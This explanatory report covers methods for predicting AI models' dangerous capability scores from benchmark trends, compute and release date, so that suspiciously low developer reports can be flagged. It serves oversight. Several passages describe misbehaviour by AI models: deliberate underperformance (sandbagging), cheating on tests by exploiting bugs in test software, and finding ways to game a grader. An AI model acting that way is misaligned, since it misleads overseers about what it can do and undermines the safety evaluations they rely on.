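# Predicting dangerous capability scores from general capability trends to flag anomalous reports

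## What it means to predict a dangerous capability score

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as planning an intrusion into a computer network or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and publish many of the scores. A high score can oblige a company to add safeguards, so the company has a reason to prefer a low one. Outsiders rarely have the access needed to repeat the test, but they can predict roughly what the score should be, because models that do well on general benchmarks (standard sets of questions and tasks) tend to do well on dangerous tasks too. If the reported score falls far below the prediction, outsiders have reason to ask the company how it tested.

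### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, a leading developer, releases each model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. The model scored 0.59 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of virology questions that include images. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic counts any score at or above that level as notable.

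Anthropic uses such scores to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Its policy sets a lower threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could replace the few specialists able to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as past the lower threshold, so it screens conversations in real time, controls who is exempt from screening, and guards the model's parameters against theft. It judged that Opus 5 had not reached the higher threshold. Anthropic could not settle this from the automated tests, because Opus 5 did about as well on them as the company's stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. It relied on other evidence, including a protein-design exercise that Mythos 5 completed and an early version of Opus 5 twice failed to finish. Checking scores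 for anomalies therefore tests only part of the evidence behind such a judgement.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement in its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, and a model that reaches High must have safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a High rating triggers security controls and, for a model released outside the company, protections against misuse, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. When its models approached High in biology in June 2025, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and more security.

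These measures cost money and annoy customers. Anthropic's filters against computer attacks also block some legitimate security work, and the company runs an exemption programme for defenders. With Opus 5 it loosened the filters to let customers look for vulnerabilities in source code. A developer whose model scores low enough avoids some of this expense and annoyance. That gives developers an incentive to get low scores, but it does not show that any developer has acted on it.

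Some testing happens outside the companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates how well models work autonomously, lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It carried out twelve of the evaluations in partnership with developers and three, all on Chinese models, without company involvement. It accepts no payment for this work. Outside testers often get little time, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the UK's AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early version of that model. Predicting a score is appealing largely because it requires no access to the model.

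### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out its ability. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and a scaffold, a program that runs the model through repeated steps and feeds the results back to it. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, five- to twentyfold would.

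An older case shows how large the effect can be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recounts that a cybersecurity benchmark's developers first reported that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of a certain class of software flaws. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

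In more recent tests, changing the setup sometimes changed the score a lot and sometimes only a little. In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's usual scaffold and under an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, though METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack on a web browser's code engine. Prompting the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early raised its average score only from 9.62 to 10.14. An outsider who sees only a final score can't easily tell how much it depended on the setup.

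A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have had a poor prompt, a missing tool or too small a budget. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point more cautiously, saying that results depend so much on the prompts and examples that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

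OpenAI's framework likewise treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of a dangerous capability test is to find an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* goes further and defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound. For misuse, it argues that a developer can have a team of testers stand in for the attackers it worries about. If the testers are at least as skilled and as well equipped, what they fail to achieve limits what the attackers could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, though they think current testing falls well short of it. On either view, a low score is reassuring only to the extent that the elicitation was good.

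Under-elicitation is testing that leaves the measured ability well below what the model could show, whether through neglect or by design. Some developers, such as Anthropic, try to prevent this. Its biology tests include a version of the model without safeguards, and it reports the highest score from several stages of training. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight developers disclose about their methods. But a description of elicitation methods does not show how much ability they missed. The prediction method addresses this gap by estimating the score that ordinary testing would have produced.

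### The method in five steps

1. Choose a general measure of the model's ability. This can be a general capability index, one number estimated from scores on many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. Training compute is an alternative.
2. Choose a reference set: other models for which both the general measure and the score on the dangerous capability test (the target test) are available, preferably from testing that one has reason to trust.
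3. Fit the relation between the two. In the simplest case this is a straight line through a scatter of points. Where many scores lie near 0% or 100%, a line through the log-odds (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate) usually fits better.
4. Read off the predicted score for the new model, and compute a range around it.
5. Compare the developer's reported score with that range. A score below the range raises a flag.

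Three statistical terms describe how well this prediction works. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the general measure would determine the target score exactly, and at 0 a straight line would not help predict it. A residual is the gap between one model's actual score and the line. It is negative when the score is below the line, and its size is then called the shortfall. A prediction interval is the range in which a new model's score should fall with a stated probability, usually 95%, if nothing unusual happened.

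The general measure has to exclude the target test. If the measure were a plain average of ten tests including the target, a target score 25 points too low would lower the average by 2.5 points. That would lower the prediction too, hiding part of the shortfall. The correlation would also look stronger than it is, because the target would be helping to predict itself, and the interval would be too narrow. It may be wise to exclude tests closely related to the target as well, since a developer that put little effort into one hacking test may have put little into the others.

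### A worked example

In an invented example, twenty reference models have an average of 140 on the general index, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 8. Their average score on a dangerous capability test is 36%, and each extra index point goes with 2 more percentage points on the test. A new model has an index of 152, which is 12 points above the average, so its predicted score is 36 + 2 × 12 = 60%.

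Suppose the reference models typically miss the line by 6.6 percentage points. The half-width of the 95% prediction interval is then

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S) = 2.10 × 6.6 × √(1 + 0.05 + 0.12) ≈ 15 points.

Here s is the typical miss, n is the number of reference models, d is the new model's distance from their average index, and S is the sum of the reference models' squared distances from that average. The multiplier t is about 2.10 for a 95% interval with twenty models. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of individual models around the line. The other two terms account for uncertainty about where the line runs, and the last grows with the new model's distance from the average. This last term matters because the models people most want to check are usually more capable than nearly all the reference models. The formula also assumes that the trend continues, which no calculation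 on past models can guarantee.

The interval runs from 45% to 75%. It is wide even though the correlation in this example is high, at about 0.93. The correlation across models of very different ability can be strong even when the prediction errors for individual models are large.

The developer reports 35%, which is 25 points below the prediction and 10 points below the interval, so the score is flagged. The flag is a reason to ask which version of the model the company tested, with what tools and budget, and whether anyone looked into why it failed. The score may be low because the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, safeguards blocked the answers, the test software was faulty, or the elicitation was weak. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Or the low score may be due to chance, since about one sound report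 in forty falls below the lower end of a 95% interval. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a rerun with a larger budget or a few days' access for an outside tester might be.

A score inside the interval is only weak evidence that the developer measured the model's full capability. A reported score of 46% would not be flagged, even if careful testing would have produced 60%. A model with special training in the subject might be capable of 80% but score 60% without being flagged. The line also describes measured scores, which are lower bounds on capability. If every developer in the reference set elicited poorly, the predicted score will be too low, and another poorly tested model will look normal.

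### How far practice has gone

Parts of this method are in use, but a non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no body that routinely uses it to flag developers' reports.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to using a predicted score to flag an anomalous report. METR compared the model's measured time horizon with two trends from earlier models, one doubling every seven months and the other every four, and found that it fell between their predictions. It also asked OpenAI to confirm that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that the results fitted the trend in training compute, that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting them, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR cited the match with expectations as one reason to doubt that the model was sandbagging, but called its evidence on that point weak.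 It did not verify OpenAI's statements, and it was checking its own measurement, not a score that a developer had reported. The 95% confidence interval for the time horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so only a very large shortfall would have stood out.

Models sometimes cheat on tests, for instance by exploiting a bug in the test software, and the score to compare with a prediction can depend on how testers count those attempts. For Codex-Max, this choice moved the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up, and the result depended heavily on how it counted those attempts.

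Anthropic already keeps its own general capability index, adapted from the ECI, and plots its models against a trend line to look for unusually fast progress, not suspiciously low scores. To look for sandbagging by Opus 5, it had a model grade 850 test transcripts. Eighteen scored above the lowest level of concern, and in sixteen of those Opus 5 had found a way to game the grader and declined to use it. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. Reading transcripts can catch a model that writes down its intention to fail, but it is a poor way to tell whether a better scaffold would have doubled the score.

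Redwood Research outlines the missing comparison, listing unsuspicious scaling trends and an unsuspicious profile of abilities as evidence against sandbagging. It adds that many capabilities may be so hard to predict that a deviation means little. Mowshowitz made the comparison by eye for Claude Opus 4.6, asking why its dangerous biology results had not risen when its score on a harmless test of creative biology was 60%, up from 52% for the previous model. He had no reference set or interval, so his comparison can't show how surprising the difference was.

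Two related practices differ in their evidence or purpose. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR weighed a capability claim by Anthropic against outside evidence, including METR's own measurements. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because models had reached the top of most relevant tests. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes measuring how well someone understands a model by having them predict its results on further tests and having a judge grade the predictions.

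Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information and access to models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European code also lets developers use general capability as evidence about danger, but to justify less scrutiny of a model rather than to flag it for more. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer may skip independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly by showing comparable benchmark performance.

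## The Epoch Capabilities Index and how well general scores predict a single test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's benchmark results into one number, which makes it a natural starting point for predicting a dangerous capability score. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs scores on only some of them, so outsiders can compare models that have no tests in common. How well the index predicts a score on another test depends on how closely results on that test track results on the others, and on how much individual models deviate from the common pattern.

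### How the index is built

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises around that point. The log-odds of the score equal α(C − D), so the curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale.

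Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using a program that adjusted them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to 1,324 actual scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and the models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put all the results on one scale. If the same models score 70% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the program assigns the second a higher difficulty and accounts for that when estimating the capability of a model tested only on the second.

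The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. That makes a WinoGrande prediction easy to work out by hand. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 1 / (1 + 0.202) ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, so the ten-point difference between the two models' scores represents almost two years of progress. Even a large difference in capability changes the score very little near 0% or 100%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, the same two models would score 18% and 84%.

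Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and requires at least four benchmark scores per model. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 nano with an index of 138.81 and a score of 8% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini with an index of 141.96 and a score of 19%. If scores on a test rise that steeply with the index, an error of a few index points changes the predicted score a lot.

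Such errors can make the predicted score too low or too high. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. The predicted score in that field would then be too low, and weak testing could go unnoticed. Developers can also train their models towards popular benchmarks, which inflates the index and makes an honest score on another test look suspiciously low. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Ho and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported with benchmarks that none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be chance.

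Epoch also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's index score can change even if nobody has retested it. Anyone who publishes a prediction should therefore record which version of the index they used.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an index point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This is a bigger problem for claims about the speed of progress than for predicting scores, because a fitted curve can convert index points into test scores whatever the size of a point. It still matters when predicting scores for models beyond the reference set, where the curve's shape is only an assumption. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the line did about as well.

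### How far scores stray from the curve

Ho and colleagues' predictions explained an average of 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction missed by about 10 percentage points. A 95% interval would extend roughly 20 points on either side of the prediction, compared with 15 in the previous section's invented example. The interval should probably be even wider for mid-range scores, because scores have less room to differ from a prediction near 0% or 100%, which lowers the average error.

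Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses on coding and Google DeepMind on image tasks. If the Claude models' GeoBench scores had been flagged as anomalous, the cause might simply have been Anthropic's priorities.

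Ho and colleagues think their method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks, because when few models do well, most of the data lie on the flat lower part of the curve. They name Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, as a benchmark where most scores cluster near the bottom. If the difficulty is overestimated, the predicted score for a strong new model will be too low, and the check will be less likely to catch poor testing.

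The best evidence for the index comes from a measure that was not among its 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used the index to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon, fitting the line on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance, while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. But the models differed widely in ability, which makes it easier to explain a large share of the variance.

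### Why high correlations flatter the method

Epoch AI has also measured how closely benchmarks agree, using rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was 0.90, and the range was 0.46 to 0.96.

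These correlations make predictions of a single score look more accurate than they are. With an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of r, the typical error of a straight-line prediction is √(1 − r²) times the spread of the scores. That is 44% of the spread for a correlation of 0.90 and 68% for 0.73. Rank correlations don't convert exactly, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Some pairs of benchmarks may also have only five models in common, in which case the usual approximation gives a correlation of 0.73 a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.98.

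The 0.90 figure is partly circular because every benchmark in the comparison is also used to calculate the index. Each benchmark is only one of 41, but it can considerably change the index of a model that has only four scores.

The correlations are also higher when a test covers models released years apart. METR's time horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Epoch AI notes that Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks might rank some of its models differently.

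A narrower range of index values lowers the correlation even when the predictions are just as accurate. In the previous section's invented example, the twenty reference models had a standard deviation of 8 index points, and the correlation was about 0.93. If all twenty had come from one year and had a standard deviation of only 2, the correlation would fall to about 0.53 with the same line and the same typical miss. The predictions would be no worse, but knowing a model's index would add little to knowing the average score of that year's models. For flagging, the typical miss among comparable models is therefore more useful than the correlation.

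Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared real models period by period on four older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 among seven models from April to September 2024, and 0.43 among four later ones. The correlation can stay high within a single year, as it did in the first period, when models still differed a great deal, from Llama 2 70B Chat to GPT-4. The four models in the last period are too few to show much, and by then the best models were close to the maximum score on some of the benchmarks.

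Krakauer also removed the time trend directly, by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. Across nineteen models and five benchmarks, this lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.82 to 0.71. Progress over time therefore explains some of the agreement, but models that score above expectation for their release date on one test still tend to do so on others.

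### How much one factor explains

Principal component analysis is another way to analyze the same data. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies it to newer benchmarks, after estimating missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so it works as a measure of general ability.

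The second component is only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weight to tests of working with computers, such as OSWorld, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components look like noise. Predictions from general ability alone should therefore work acceptably for most tests, with a small bias that depends on who built the model.

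In other datasets, the first component explains a much larger share of the variance. In Krakauer's analysis of nineteen models and five benchmarks, it explained 90%, and still 77% after he removed the time trend. On the four older benchmarks, its share was 92% in the year to March 2024, 80% in the following six months and 64% after that. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers began to build models that reason at length before answering. The 64% figure again comes from only four models, so it is at best weak evidence of a decline.

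Krakauer then subtracted the first component and found that the remaining scores on the five tests had an average correlation of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation, because removing the common part of five tests with nearly equal weights forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25. The average is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off between skills. Even after the subtraction, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science rose and fell together, as did those in school mathematics and programming. A model may thus be strong or weak across a whole group of related tests, so several low scores in one group are not independent evidence.

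### One underlying ability, or training for everything

Epoch's essay on Claudiness describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that raises it improves its model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers train for all of them.

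The distinction matters most for a test nobody trained for. In the deep world, a strong model should do well on it anyway, so a low score needs an explanation. In the contingent world, the score depends on how much related material the developer included in training. Two models with the same index could differ widely on a virology test because one developer sells to biologists and the other to programmers. The lower score would be genuine, and the prediction interval would have to be wide enough to allow for it. If developers' priorities changed, an interval based on older models could also become too narrow without anyone noticing.

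Epoch counts the second component as a bit of evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports that view, though training in one field may still help in others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still treats the cause of the correlations as an open question. One way to settle it would be to give models an unusual test that none had seen and check whether the scores follow general ability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tests would be unusual.

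*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models differently. The rankings became much more alike after every model received a short round of training on each task, starting from a single example. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from unequal practice. This fits a mixture of the two views, in which models have a general potential but need some practice to show it. Giving each model the same practice before a dangerous capability test might make the scores easier to predict, and it would also be a form of elicitation.

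Scores may also rise together because larger models do better on most tests, whether or not there is one underlying ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be largely a stand-in for model size. When he modelled size and capabilities separately, he predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than with observational scaling laws, an existing method that extracts general factors from benchmark scores.

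A profile of several abilities might also predict better than a single score. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, a system that uses such profiles to predict whether a model will succeed at a new task. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### Predicting hidden scores

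The most direct way to test a prediction method is to hide known scores and try to recover them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) did this with BenchPress in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. BenchPress converts percentages to log-odds, accounts for each model's general level and each benchmark's difficulty, and uses two factors to model the remaining pattern. Using more than two made the predictions worse.

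With half of each model's scores hidden, the predictions had a median absolute error of 4.6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the median because a few large misses would dominate an average, but those large misses are the ones that would cause false alarms when flagging reports. If the errors followed a bell curve, a median of 4.6 would correspond to a standard deviation of 6.8 and a 95% interval of about 13 points either side of the prediction. The real errors include more large misses than that, so the interval has to be wider.

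Much of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that different test software can shift a score by more than 5 points. Many of their scores come from developers' own reports, so BenchPress predicts what a developer would probably publish, which may differ from what a careful independent test would find.

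They also tried a more realistic exercise, predicting the scores of 27 newly released models from older models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten. The last figure understates the error because the known scores are counted as predictions with zero error. If a model has 40 scores and ten are known, two-thirds of the real predictions miss by at least the reported median.

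The paper also reports that errors were smaller when many models had taken the target test, when another benchmark tracked it closely, and when the reference set included recent models and at least one with a similar profile. Errors were larger when scores on the target test varied widely. Across the 84 models, the error differed by a factor of about 40. Dangerous capability tests are unlikely to meet the first condition for small errors, because developers publish few scores on tests they keep private.

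The previous section suggested leaving out tests closely related to the target. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every benchmark in the target's category, the prediction error did not change detectably. The error did grow when they hid the benchmarks whose scores tracked the target most closely, whatever their subject. An outsider could therefore probably predict a hacking score without other hacking scores, as long as some other test tracks it well.

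A language model can make such predictions too. Given the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points when it was also told the names of the model and the benchmark, and 4.70 points when it was not. The names may have reduced the error by letting it recall memorized published results. If so, its predictions would be a poor check on a developer, because they might repeat the developer's figure.

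### Models stronger than the reference set

The evidence is less favourable for models more capable than any in the reference set. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for a related task, estimating a model's full score on a benchmark from its answers to at most 50 of the questions. The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each.

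When the new models and the reference models were drawn at random from the same group, a simple regression cut the average error by 37% compared with averaging a model's scores on a random sample of questions. When the weaker models were used as the reference set to predict the strongest models' scores, most methods did no better than the plain average. One method, adapted from another area of statistics, still had an advantage, but usually a modest one. The methods relied on new models resembling the reference models, and they lost accuracy as the resemblance weakened.

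Predicting a dangerous capability score from other tests is in one respect harder than the task Zhang and colleagues faced. They could always fall back on the average of the sampled answers, which came from the test itself. An outsider checking a developer has no trustworthy answers from the target test, so the prediction depends entirely on that test's past relationship with the others continuing.

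BenchPress predicted newly released models fairly well, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose those models by release date and number of known scores, regardless of whether they were stronger than all earlier models. They also left out the latest releases. Their result supports using the method to check a new model that resembles existing ones. For a model that leads on nearly every benchmark, the prediction interval should be wider than past errors suggest, and a flag should carry less weight. An outsider could repeat the calculation once other developers had released comparable models, but by then the first model might have been in use for months.

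## Forecasts from training compute and release date

The predictions in the previous section all start from a model's scores on other tests, and those scores depend on how well somebody ran the tests. Poor testing can't change a model's training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), or its release date, which is public.

### What compute leaves unexplained

For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

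Outsiders usually don't know N or D for the models that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and training compute was among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria and the companies also changed. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published a compute figure in 2024 but not in 2025.

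Epoch AI estimates many of the missing figures from the chips a developer used, how long they ran, and how much of their theoretical speed the training achieved, typically 30–50%. When it lacks the details to do this or to count operations, it may infer compute from benchmark scores, as it did for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those estimates summarize benchmark results, so they lack the independence from benchmarks that made compute attractive.

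Even exact compute figures would leave much of the variation in scores unexplained, because some models score far higher than others trained with the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32% of the variation in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Adding the developer and release period still left 47% unexplained.

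Compute efficiency varied widely even between models from the same developer and period. Among the main developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. In this dataset, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a 41-fold difference in efficiency changes the log-odds by 0.79 × log₁₀(41) ≈ 1.27. If a typical model scored 50%, a model at the 90th percentile trained with the same compute would score about 65%, and one at the 10th about 35%. Assuming a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval would run from about 27% to 73%. Changing the assumed speed of the chips from 30% to 50% of their maximum would shift the prediction by only about 4 points.

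Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This is higher than the 32% because it comes from breaking down the scores of the best models of their time, Llama 2 70B and later GPT-4.5, and compute grew almost 5,000-fold between those two. An outsider checking a developer's report would usually compare models with much more similar compute, where other differences matter more.

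GPT-4.5's score would have looked low. It scored 84.6% after a correction for guessing, but it would have scored about 95% if it had been as efficient relative to OpenAI's other models as Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. This gap can be explained without supposing that OpenAI hid the model's academic knowledge. Part of it may not be real, because the compute figures for large proprietary models in this dataset are outside estimates.

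Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does while answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their data did not record that computation. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, omitted OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, because he had no compute estimate for it. He also found that newer models outperformed older ones trained with the same compute, so a line fitted to old models will tend to underpredict a new model's score.

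### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, accounted for unequal efficiency by replacing compute with a few dimensions of ability. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama 2). The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three explained about 97%. They interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

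Their method separates two relationships:

log-odds of the score = β·S + α

S = θ log(C) + ν

S is the model's position on the three components, and C is its training compute. θ and ν differ between families because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently, while β and α depend only on the test being predicted. Within a family, the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. If a developer keeps its compute secret, outsiders can measure S from benchmarks and use only the first equation.

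In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, the components predicted scores much more accurately than compute did. Ruan and colleagues also used the results of weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. That evidence is more limited because they held out only two models on one set and one on the other.

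In another experiment, they fitted separate curves for models that answered mathematics questions directly and models prompted to reason step by step. Both curves predicted the scores of stronger models well. With enough data, an outsider might therefore be able to predict the score a model should get with a particular elicitation technique. If a developer reported a lower score, the outsider could ask whether it had used that technique.

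Replacing compute with ability does bring back the dependence on benchmark scores. The ECI makes the same trade with a single dimension.

### Six ways to forecast a score

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six forecasting methods. Each starts from either training compute or release date and predicts the benchmark score, either directly or by first predicting a measure of general ability. That measure is either the first principal component of benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

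They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors (root mean squared errors), in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
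|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave lower errors than compute on both of the indirect routes. These errors cover only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, for compute, no model with less compute) had outscored. That restriction makes sense for forecasting the best score at a given time, but it excludes the models that matter for flagging, those that scored lower than expected.

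Pimpale and colleagues also measured the errors for all the models, using each model's actual Elo rating or principal component instead of a forecast of it. The typical error was 6.8 points with the principal component, 8.0 with Elo, 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with release date. Doubling these errors gives a rough 95% interval of about 14 points either side of a prediction from the component, 20 from compute and 29 from release date. Release date gives the largest errors because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones.

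### How the forecasts turned out

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. They used release date instead of training compute because developers no longer published compute for most leading models. They forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems on which a score of 1 is the level of a human expert.

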